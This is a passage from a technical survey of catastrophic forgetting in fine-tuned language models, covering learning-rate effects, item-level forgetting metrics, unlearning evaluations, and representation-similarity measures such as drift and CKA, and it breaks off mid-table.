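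Two changes to the training procedure altered the timing of the decay without affecting the early suppression. One adds a small pull towards the original weights θ₀ at every step, and the other is ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda(\theta_0-\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\lambda\theta.$$

A strong enough pull towards the original weights preserved the old representations for the whole run. A linear probe trained only on kept rules could still identify the symbol behind a deleted rule almost perfectly. A weaker pull only delayed the loss of these representations. In both cases, the model stopped using the deleted rules, because suppressing them takes only a small change in the weights.

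Weight decay sped up the loss of hidden abilities. It moves the weights substantially over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1. Weight decay therefore damages the representations first if noise alone would take a million steps to do so, but it makes little difference if noise would take only 10,000. Since weight decay is common in fine-tuning, a long run may lose hidden abilities sooner than its learning rate alone would suggest.

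### Relearning the old rules and the old language

Relearning can help test whether an ability is still stored, but slower relearning alone doesn't prove that the underlying representation has decayed. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning, retrained them on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules returned. This number began to rise while the representations were still intact, because the model had more and more suppression to undo.

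The comparison with an untrained network is more informative. After suppression but before the representations decayed, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. At the last checkpoint, after the representations had decayed, it relearned only the rules at the very top faster than a new network did. This test used a single training run, so the exact times may not be typical.

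Luo and colleagues' 34-million-parameter bilingual model allows a similar comparison on real text. It was pretrained on 3.3 billion tokens, with each sentence appearing at random in English or French and machine translation supplying the other language. Its French representations began to deteriorate after roughly 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning.

The researchers measured how much the model still gained from French context by comparing its predictions of an English sentence after relevant French sentences with those after unrelated ones. Before the representations deteriorated, a relevant French context helped about as much as a relevant English one. By the end of fine-tuning, it helped little more than it did in a model that had never trained on French.

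They also returned to bilingual training from the checkpoints at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Recovery was almost immediate from step 100, but from step 1,000 onwards it was nearly as slow as teaching French to a model that knew only English. Even that English-only model learned French faster than a randomly initialised one, so without it as a baseline, the researchers could have mistaken transferred knowledge of English for remembered French.

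The results were similar when they fine-tuned on French alone, left out weight decay, or replaced French with Turkish, whose grammar is much less like that of English. However, they tested how the two times depend on the learning rate only in the artificial grammar, so it's not clear that noise also caused the loss of French. The model lost French early, while it was still adapting to English-only text, so a persistent gradient could have contributed. Repeating the French experiment at several learning rates would help to separate the two causes.

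### How far the evidence extends

There is little evidence from larger pretrained models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-writing model. They rewrote Python files to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, then checked whether the model lost the other styles. They report a similar gap between suppression and decay only "in limited cases". Formatting is a narrow test because it doesn't change what a program does, so the result is weak evidence of how long a model retains facts or the ability to reason.

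The theory is incomplete even for the grammar. The time it takes to suppress a rule at level ℓ, counting from the bottom, is roughly proportional to

$$m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2},$$

where m_keep is the number of expansions that remain for each symbol. With three remaining, the formula gives relative times of about 1.7, 3, 5.2 and 9 for the four levels, so rules at the top take about five times as long to disappear as those at the bottom.

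Luo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the hidden states are fixed and only the output head learns. Deleting rules higher in the tree changes the next-token probabilities less, so the first gradient step is smaller and suppression should take longer. But they can justify this argument only for the bottom level. When they trained a linearised version of the transformer, which can't change its features, it suppressed the bottom rules at the predicted speed but the higher ones more slowly than predicted. The real network must therefore change its features somewhat even in the fast phase, without yet separating the deleted rules from their synonyms. Why the formula still works for the higher levels is an open problem.

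The explanation of the slow phase is also incomplete. The square law describes how decay depends on the learning rate, but it doesn't give the distance D₂ at which a representation fails. Models trained on grammars with eight or ten expansions per symbol lost their representations later than those trained on the grammar with six, but they had also trained for longer and had larger weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grammar.

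Perhaps the biggest limitation is that the main experiments only remove rules, whereas most sequential fine-tuning teaches a model something new. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the rules at one level with a new random set. The model's predictions got worse, then improved as it learned the new rules. But the hidden-state measurements covered only the new grammar, so they couldn't show whether the old representations had survived.

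### Learning more slowly to forget less

If accumulated noise causes lasting damage, a lower learning rate η should reduce that damage even when the model learns just as much. Learning the new behaviour takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η. Over that many steps, the random movement is proportional to η√(1/η), or √η. Cutting the learning rate to a third would therefore reduce random movement by about 42%.

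In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models of about one billion parameters on conversations and compared checkpoints with the same training loss. Models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six general multiple-choice tests, and the main directions of their hidden states had rotated further from those of the original model.

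Rofin and colleagues, however, offer an explanation other than noise. Within a single training step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step's size, but the loss improved less than proportionally. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the hidden states by 0.02 radians, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by 0.16 and rotates them by 0.04 radians. Lowering the loss by 0.8 then takes either eight small steps, which rotate the hidden states by a total of 0.16 radians, or five large ones, which rotate them by 0.20.

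Much of the rotation happened early in training, whereas the decay in the grammar came late. Both could occur in the same model, because hidden states can rotate without losing information. q measures something more specific than rotation, namely whether the model still treats a deleted rule like its synonyms.

A low learning rate can greatly reduce forgetting. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on medical calculations and on classifying products for online shopping. A rate of 0.000001 usually worked nearly as well on the new task as higher rates, with much less damage to mathematics, coding and instruction following. They note that many studies reporting severe forgetting used rates 5 to 20 times as high.

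Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found the same thing in Qwen2.5-7B. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on a tool-use task but kept 9.27 points more of its average score on earlier abilities. This weakens the earlier conclusion that supervised fine-tuning forgets more than reinforcement learning because it doesn't train the model on its own samples. In one of the settings behind that conclusion, supervised fine-tuning with certain learning rates and batch sizes matched reinforcement learning on the new task and forgot essentially nothing.

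A low rate doesn't always suffice. On questions from the US bar exam, the best compromise for supervised fine-tuning in Joshi and colleagues' experiments gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on earlier abilities. Restricting the loss to three points left a gain of only 7.3. Lin and colleagues also found cases in which some general ability was lost, or the new task suffered noticeably, at a low rate. They derive an upper limit on the increase in the old loss for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task:

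$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda.$$

Here λ measures the size of each step, not the regularisation strength above, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the formula guarantees less forgetting at lower learning rates, but not zero forgetting.

### Capacity, curvature and unused tokens

A small model can hold only a limited amount of information, even with careful training. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a transformer can store about two to four bits per parameter. For a model with six million parameters, that is 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The paper compares two models of this size, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. Both were then fine-tuned on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. The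 lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve in either language only by getting worse in the other.

These experiments measured loss, not hidden states, so they don't show directly that Spanish overwrote English. But overwriting is a good explanation, because the penalty should have kept the old predictions in use if the model had room for both languages. Larger models that had reached the same pretraining loss forgot less, but Joshi and colleagues still found catastrophic forgetting at some learning rates in a model with 14 billion parameters.

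*Forgetting in Language Models* also found that, in models with spare capacity, lower learning rates reduced forgetting at the same final loss on the new data. The benefit levelled off as the rate fell, but the number of training steps kept growing in inverse proportion to the rate. Mixing old or self-generated text into the training data allowed a high learning rate with little forgetting.

The distance that the weights travel is a poor guide to the damage by itself. Joshi and colleagues compared several measures of distance and found no noticeable difference between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer a possible reason. Near the end of pretraining, the gradient of the old loss is small, so the increase in that loss depends mainly on its curvature:

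$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

where Δθ is the change in the weights and κ is the curvature in that direction. If two models move a distance of 2, and the curvature is 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other, the old loss rises by 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The approximation also fits the square law for decay, since random movement makes the squared distance grow with η²t. It holds only for fairly small changes, however.

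Watts and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining models to keep their loss low even when their weights shifted slightly. For a 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on code then raised the loss on the old data by 0.1 instead of 0.5, with the same loss on the new data. Giving OLMo-2-1B a late stage of this training reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on math by 31%.

Ordinary pretraining may make models more fragile in this respect. Rofin and colleagues found that estimated curvature rose sharply when developers lowered the learning rate near the end of pretraining, and that later checkpoints forgot more. But when they continued pretraining one model for 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the rate, curvature was similar in both runs. They suspect the runs were too short or the different data interfered, so the causal link is still uncertain.

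Besides noise, a persistent gradient can also cause lasting damage. *A Deafening Silence* attributes the forgetting it located in the output head to such a gradient, which pushes slightly at nearly every step against each token that is rare or absent in the new data. If the gradient is 10⁻⁷, Adam divides it by its own size plus a constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, so the weight still moves by about 91% of the learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output head reduces the movement to about 0.1% of the learning rate. In seven settings, this change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming the new learning.

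Undoing the changes to the output head after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. This is surprising if the damage is confined to those weights, and the rest of the network may have adapted to them during training. If so, forgetting can start in the output head even though restoring the head later doesn't repair it.

It's unclear how much of the forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning comes from damage to the model's representations. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, catastrophic forgetting began early, and most of the drop came from tasks that required writing code, solving problems or following instructions. Multiple-choice scores for knowledge and common sense were comparatively stable. The early onset and the difference between tasks fit a loss of access to representations better than their slow decay, but the two kinds of test also covered different abilities. Testing the same ability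 in both formats would be more informative.

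## Losses and false alarms in output tests

An output test grades a model's answers to questions. The model can pass or fail regardless of whether the internal basis of the tested ability is intact or damaged, so there are four possible cases.

| | Internal basis intact | Internal basis damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model, gets almost the same questions right as it did before its last stage of training. | Hypothetical: a model can no longer do long division, but its fine-tuning data happened to contain the test's problems with their answers. |
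| Fails the test | Zheng and colleagues' model answers about 10% of the questions on its invented biographies, but nearly all of them after brief retraining on other people. | Luo, Lee and colleagues' bilingual model writes no French after 10,000 steps of English, and relearns it nearly as slowly as a model that never knew it. |

The evidence for INTELLECT-2 comes from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They suspect this stage of training barely changed the model, but they judged it by its answers, so the claim that its basis is intact is an inference.

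Luo, Lee and colleagues' grammar model came close to the hypothetical case because the late damage to its representations appeared almost only in prompts with deleted rules.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

Suppose two models score 25% on a test with four options per question. One has lost its knowledge of the subject and picks at random. The other retains the knowledge to answer every question, but fine-tuning has trained it to reply "A" every time, and A is correct for a quarter of the questions. Accuracy measures only whether the final choice was right, so it doesn't show that the first model needs to be retrained on the subject while the second needs its bias toward "A" corrected.

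Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study of deliberate unlearning by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap. It covered 23 publicly available models that developers had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. On the standard multiple-choice test, the models' accuracy had dropped towards the level expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. In 14 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

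The other nine models may have lost more, but failing a second test doesn't prove erasure either. Some unlearning methods disturbed the models mainly on text about cybersecurity, while others also disturbed them on unrelated text.

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) also reports that facts a model seemed to have forgotten when asked standard questions could still surface.

### Losses that an average hides

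Output tests can also miss real losses. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it gets 80 of those 600 wrong and 80 others right. Its accuracy is still 60%, although it has lost about 13% of its original correct answers. This would matter to a hospital if the losses were about drug interactions and the gains were about films.

Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the answers to each question before and after training. For N questions, the share lost is

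$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{question } i \text{ right before, wrong after}\}.$$

The share gained, G, is the share of test questions the model answered wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterward. Accuracy changes by G − F, where F is the share lost, so average accuracy is the same whether the model loses 8% and gains 8% or nothing changes.

In a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. Wrong guesses should then outnumber lucky ones by k − 1 to one, so a model with accuracy a gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. They multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result:

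$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(F - \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1},\; 0\right).$$

For example, suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with no gains. F is 10%, and the lucky share before training is 20%/3, or about 6.7%. The correction is 6.7% × 30% = 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

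This correction is too small if models make a fresh guess each time. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers, guesses the rest, and doesn't change between two tests. In the first test, it guesses correctly on 10% of all questions. In the second, it gets three quarters of those wrong, so F is 7.5%. The formula subtracts only 3%, because it uses the error rate over all questions instead of the higher error rate on questions the model has to guess. The unchanged model would appear to have forgotten the answers to 4.5% of the questions.

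Real models seem to repeat their guesses more often than this, since INTELLECT-2's corrected loss was only 1.3%. Testing an unchanged model twice and counting how many answers differ would give a more direct baseline.

### What item-level scoring found

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training, on benchmarks with close to 100 subdivisions. The table shows a few of their results, all corrected for guessing. "Known" is the estimated share of questions that the model answered correctly without guessing. It uses a different correction from the lost and gained shares, so the columns don't add up exactly.

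| Model and training | Lost | Gained | Known before | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, further pretraining on code | 7.6% | 6.2% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 8B, training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | 9.3% | 15.4% | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| OpenMath2 8B, large-scale training on mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% | 54.5% | 21.1% |
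| INTELLECT-2 32B, reinforcement learning for reasoning | 1.3% | 1.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions and suitable responses, left Llama's overall score almost unchanged but produced large gains and losses in individual categories. In mathematics, the known share rose from 30.5% to 46.9%. In a category they call culture, made up of one test on sports and one on film recommendations, it fell from 79.1% to 46.2%.

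Part of this drop may come from a difference in prompts rather than from the change in weights. The original models received prompts with worked examples, while the instruction-tuned models received only instructions.

Harmon and colleagues call losses below 10% low and losses between 10% and 20% moderate. They conclude that widely used training methods cause much less forgetting than the research literature suggests. Larger models tended to forget less. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 lost 8.5% at 3 billion parameters and 6.7% at 32 billion.

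These labels can make the losses sound smaller than they are, because the percentages are shares of all questions, including those the model already got wrong. Llama's loss of 10.8% is about a fifth of the 54.5% it answered correctly before.

### Right answers in the wrong format

Harmon and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it still has but doesn't show. When they read individual answers, they found that some models gave the right answer in a form that the grading program didn't recognise.

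Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for 7 + 5 and option C is 12. A model that replies "12" is correct, but a program that looks for the letter C marks it wrong. Models trained on code gave the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers. Others put their answers inside Python code.

The prompt also made a big difference. Models further pretrained on code seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with ordinary chat prompts, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples showing the expected format. In the final version of the paper, Harmon and colleagues also used a language model to find the answers in free-form text, so the results depend less on a rigid grading program.

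A format error is a false alarm about arithmetic ability, but it can be a real failure to follow instructions. The reply is still unusable in software that accepts only a letter. Lenient grading better estimates what the model knows, while strict grading better estimates how well it will work in that software, so it helps to report both scores.

### Abilities missing from the test

Better scoring can't reveal the loss of an ability that the test leaves out. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture that included legal data. Relative to the original model, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on a test of following instructions. Its score on tasks in several languages fell by 16.4%, which a developer using only the first two tests would have missed.

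Thede and colleagues divide language models' abilities into 14 areas and measure them with 28 existing benchmarks. Seven of those areas, including using software tools and staying consistent over a long conversation, were missing from all 13 earlier studies of forgetting they compared.

They define forgetting very broadly, though, to include any harmful drift in behaviour, and they list a 4.3% change in the legal model's verbosity among its losses. A model that writes longer or shorter answers hasn't necessarily lost an ability.

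Even 28 benchmarks test only the questions they include. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated new questions to look for harmless knowledge that models had lost as a side effect of deliberate unlearning. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the generated questions, although the original model could answer them. The researchers were searching for weak spots, so this figure doesn't measure how much of its total knowledge the model had lost. But the standard benchmarks had not revealed these gaps.

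### A dip that passes

The timing of a test matters as well. Evolution strategies are a way to train a model without computing gradients. At each iteration, the method makes N copies of the model, adds random noise ε_n to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on the new task. It then moves the original weights θ towards the noise that did well:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat r_n\,\epsilon_n.$$

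Here r̂_n is the copy's score relative to the others and α sets the size of the step.

In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They also tracked the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. In the run they plotted, HellaSwag accuracy fell 8 points over the first 300 iterations, then returned to its original level by the end.

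A tester who checked only at iteration 300 would have reported forgetting that no longer showed up in a test at the end. Training on number puzzles is unlikely to have retaught the model how everyday texts continue, so the ability was probably still stored at the low point. A single test could also mislead in Palit and colleagues' study, where recall of old facts collapsed and partly returned while the model trained on new ones.

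The recovery wasn't reliable, however. Over three runs, HellaSwag accuracy ended 8.2 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so at least one run finished well below its starting point. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to a random walk in directions that hardly affect the new task. In a simplified model of this walk, the expected squared distance from the original weights after T iterations is

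$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N},$$

where d is the number of weights. Raising N from 30 to 128 should therefore roughly halve the distance, and it did. It also reduced the average loss across six old tasks from 5.2 points to 0.6. A random walk can raise a score as easily as lower it, so a recovery seen at one checkpoint may also be temporary.

The earlier *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs (2026)* reached a more negative conclusion about evolution strategies. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on Countdown with this method, its HellaSwag accuracy declined steadily, but accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. HellaSwag was the only old task the paper tracked.

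Schweighofer and colleagues found a similar advantage for GRPO when the new task was Countdown. But when they trained on logic problems, GRPO caused considerable forgetting, mostly on school mathematics. Whether a training method appears safe can thus depend on both the new task and the old tasks tested.

Testing at several checkpoints would reveal many temporary dips, but the tests can still end too soon. In Luo, Lee and colleagues' grammar, the slow decay began long after the model's ordinary outputs had settled.

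### What output tests do well and what they can't settle

Output tests measure what users encounter. Someone who asks about a drug interaction gets no benefit from a correct answer that the model stores but doesn't give. The tests also work on models whose weights are not public. Internal measurements depend on output tests too, because a change in hidden states is a useful warning only if it accompanies a failure that matters.

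Relearning tests can help explain a failed output test. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then tested them on others that can't be inferred from the first set. The models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning, which means they still stored much of the information, as with Zheng and colleagues' biographies.

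Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations introduce so much new information that they may teach the model the knowledge again. They also found that results varied considerably across tasks. Testing on facts independent of the ones introduced avoids the first problem, but a skill is much harder to divide into independent parts. For example, practising half of a set of long-division problems teaches a model how to solve the other half.

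A relearning test therefore needs a baseline model that never had the skill, like the English-only model in the French experiment. Even then, slow relearning doesn't prove that the skill was completely erased.

Relearning also changes the model's weights, so the test measures what a model can regain rather than what it can do now. The test also doesn't show which layer or computation caused the original failure.

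A model can pass a test with a memorised answer or a damaged representation, because a correct answer looks the same however the model produced it. New questions can expose either problem, but only if the tester thinks of a case where it changes the answer. For the grammar model, that meant writing prompts with deleted rules, which was easy only because the researchers had chosen those rules themselves. Testers who only grade answers also can't detect a shrinking logit margin before the answer changes.

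## Measuring how far hidden states have moved

A researcher who has a model's weights can look for damage before any answer changes, by comparing the hidden states that two checkpoints compute for the same text. The researcher runs a fixed set of inputs, such as 64 coding problems, through the checkpoint from before fine-tuning and records the hidden state of one token per input, usually the last token of the prompt, after every layer. The researcher then does the same with the later checkpoint and compares the two sets of hidden states layer by layer.

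The researcher has to run both checkpoints on identical text. To study hidden states partway through an answer, the researcher gives both checkpoints the same written answer, because if each generated its own, some of the difference would come from the words. Running one checkpoint twice on the same text is a useful check, since the measured change should be zero.

The comparison requires a number for how much a set of vectors has changed. Three measures are common, and they can disagree.

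### Drift, cosine similarity and CKA

Let h_i be the old hidden state for input i and h′_i the new one. Relative root-mean-square drift compares the size of the changes with the size of the old vectors:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \lVert h'_i - h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2}}.$$

A drift of 100% means that the changes are as large as the old vectors. Long vectors affect the drift more than short ones. If two old hidden states have lengths 10 and 1 and each moves a distance of 1, they have changed by 10% and 100%, but the drift for the pair is only 14%. The median percentage change per input is therefore useful to report as well.

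Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$c_i = \frac{h_i \cdot h'_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h'_i\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if the new vector is at right angles to the old one. For a single input, drift follows from the cosine c and the ratio g of the new length to the old:

$$r^2 = (g-1)^2 + 2g(1-c).$$

If the length is unchanged and the cosine is 0.92, r² is 0.16 and the drift is 40%. So drift can be considerable even when the cosine is high, and percentages from studies that use different measures can't be compared without conversion.

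Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear CKA, which compares the relationships between inputs instead of the individual vectors. One first subtracts the average hidden state from each set. Then one computes the dot product for every pair of inputs, once with the old hidden states and once with the new. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables of dot products:

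$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(h_i\cdot h_j)(h'_i\cdot h'_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(h_i\cdot h_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(h'_i\cdot h'_j)^2}}.$$

The following changes affect the three measures very differently.

| Change | Drift | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every hidden state | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate every hidden state by 90 degrees in the same way | 141% | 0 | 1 |
| Add one vector to every hidden state | Grows with the vector | Usually below 1 | 1 |
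| Move one of 1,000 hidden states very far away | Very large | Still 1 for the other 999 | Close to 0 |

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotation and overall scale, because networks trained from different random starting weights can represent the same information in rotated coordinates. That reason doesn't apply to two checkpoints of one fine-tuned model, which share a starting point. If fine-tuning leaves the output head unchanged, a rotation of the last hidden states can change every answer while CKA stays at 1.

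CKA also misses any shift that is identical for all inputs, because it subtracts the average, which removes the shift. The shift that Palit and colleagues found behind the collapse of old facts was nearly identical across inputs. A completely uniform shift could make a model fail on every old fact without lowering CKA.

### False alarms and missed changes

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) derived a formula for how far CKA falls when some hidden states move away from the rest. By their formula, if 1,000 hidden states vary about equally in 25 directions, moving a single typical one far enough away lowers CKA to about 0.005, though the other 999 haven't changed. CKA can also fall sharply when the hidden states for two classes of inputs move further apart, even if the same classifier still separates them perfectly.

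CKA can also stay high when useful information is lost. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the low-variance directions hardly affected CKA but significantly lowered the accuracy of probes. An ability that depends on those directions could therefore disappear with little change in CKA.

Too few inputs can push CKA towards 1. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA gives high scores even to unrelated random data when each vector has many more numbers than there are inputs. For N inputs and P numbers per vector in both sets, an approximation they cite reduces to

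$$\text{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

With 64 inputs and 2,560 numbers per vector, this is about 0.98. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. A debiased version of CKA gives about zero for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the inputs in one of the two sets as a control. If the score hardly falls, it carries little information about individual inputs.

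A few dimensions can dominate both drift and cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five "rogue" dimensions of a language model's hidden states accounted for most of the variation in similarity but had little effect on the model's behaviour. The paper recommends standardising each dimension before comparing hidden states. Luo and colleagues did this when they measured whether the grammar model still treated synonyms alike.

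CKA can still be useful. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a model that matches images with text and found that an early CKA score predicted how much the model would retain. But CKA, drift and cosine similarity don't measure what share of an ability has survived.

### From drift to the logit margin

How drift affects an answer depends on the drift's direction. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) gives an exact relation for models whose output head stays frozen during fine-tuning.

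Let h be the vector that enters the output head, after the final normalisation if the model has one. The head has an output vector u and a constant b for each token, and the token's logit is u · h + b. The margin of the correct token y over a rival c is therefore

$$m_{\text{old}} = (u_y-u_c)\cdot h + (b_y-b_c).$$

Fine-tuning moves h to h + e, where e is the drift vector. Since the output vectors and constants haven't changed, subtracting the old margin from the new one leaves only

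$$m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}} = (u_y-u_c)\cdot e.$$

The change in the margin is the projection of the drift onto the difference between the two output vectors, multiplied by the length of that difference. For example, if the difference vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the old margin is 10, a drift with a projection of −2 changes the margin by −10, which reduces it to 0.

| Drift | Length of drift | Change in margin | New margin | Top answer |
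|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.4, −1.8) | 3 | 7.2 − 7.2 = 0 | 10 | Same |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | −1.8 − 3.2 = −5 | 5 | Same |
| (−1.26, −1.68) | 2.1 | −3.78 − 6.72 = −10.5 | −0.5 | Rival |

The longest drift leaves the margin unchanged because it is at right angles to the difference vector. A second drift, one third as long, halves the margin but doesn't change the answer. A drift in the same direction as the second, but slightly more than twice as long, changes the answer.

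Dividing the margin by the length of the difference vector gives the shortest drift that could produce a tie, here 10/5 = 2. A token that scores lower than the runner-up may need less drift to tie. For example, a token that trails by 12 but has a difference vector of length 8 needs a drift of only 1.5. The top answer can't change if the drift is shorter than the smallest such distance over the whole vocabulary. A longer drift may or may not change it.

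Calculating the projection is equivalent to subtracting one logit from the other, so the relation adds no information to the logits and doesn't forecast forgetting. It does explain why the length of the drift alone can't determine forgetting. Unlike measuring drift, calculating the projection requires knowing which token is correct. If fine-tuning also changes the output head, the margin gains another term, the new hidden state multiplied by the change in the difference vector. That term could be important in the cases where *A Deafening Silence* traced forgetting to the head.

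Wu also derives a limit on how much the loss on a set of inputs can change:

$$|\Delta L| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert U\rVert\, D.$$

D is the root-mean-square length of the drift vectors on those same inputs, and ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which the output head can lengthen a vector. Small drift therefore guarantees a small change in loss only on the inputs where the drift was measured, so small drift on math problems doesn't rule out a large change in loss on Navajo grammar questions.

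### Seven languages and three ways to store them

Wu used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to test how much the choice of inputs matters. The model has 48 layers and 125 billion parameters, of which about 6 billion are active for any one token. It also has an N-gram memory, a table with another 51 billion parameters. For each token, the model uses only that token and the one or two before it to select rows from the table, then adds the result to the hidden states at the second layer.

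The model learned seven tasks in a row. In each, it received the dictionary form of a word and a grammatical description and had to produce the right inflected form. The languages were Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic, with 5,000 training examples each. Wu compared three ways to update the model:

- **N-gram memory:** training changes only the table rows that the current task's examples use.
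- **Shared LoRA:** one set of LoRA matrices continues training through all seven tasks.
- **Merged LoRA:** each task gets new LoRA matrices, which Wu adds permanently to the original weights before the next task.

The output head stayed frozen in all three. Wu measured how far the vector entering the head had drifted. On 128 math problems and 64 coding problems, which were not used for training in any task, Wu compared the vector with the original model's. On 64 held-out questions from each language, Wu compared it with the vector from the checkpoint saved just after the model had learned that language.

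| Method | Drift on math | Drift on code | Mean drift on learned languages | Mean rise in loss on learned languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram memory | 26.4% | 15.1% | 39.2% | 0.305 |
| Shared LoRA | 97.3% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 0.300 |
| Merged LoRA | 64.4% | 35.0% | 29.8% | 0.157 |

The last two columns cover six languages and exclude Amharic, because no training followed it. The N-gram memory showed as much forgetting of the learned languages as shared LoRA, and almost twice as much as merged LoRA, although it lost by far the least in math and code.

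By layer 9, drift had reached 31% on the learned languages but only 4% on general inputs. The memory's design explains much of this difference. If later training hasn't changed any row that an input uses, the input's hidden states stay exactly the same. General text uses few of the changed rows. Questions about different languages share rows, including those for the fixed wording around every question, so training on one language changes the hidden states for another.

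Wu then compared drift with the rise in loss across all 18 combinations of six languages and three methods. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85. Wu also added an empty table to Llama-3-8B, which has no such memory, and trained the model on the same languages. This time the correlation was 0.71, and the table again had the least drift on general inputs but not the least forgetting.

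A low forgetting score can also mean that the model had little to forget. With the N-gram memory, the model got 13 of the 64 Northern Sami questions right just after learning the language and 13 at the end, despite 40% drift and a higher loss. With LoRA, it got 31 or 32 right at first and 22 or 27 at the end, so it forgot more but still scored higher than with the N-gram memory.

### Large drift with a lower loss

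On the math problems, all three methods lowered the loss on the reference solutions, and the method with the most drift lowered it most.

| Method | Drift on math | Mean cosine | CKA | Change in loss | Problems solved, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | – | 71 |
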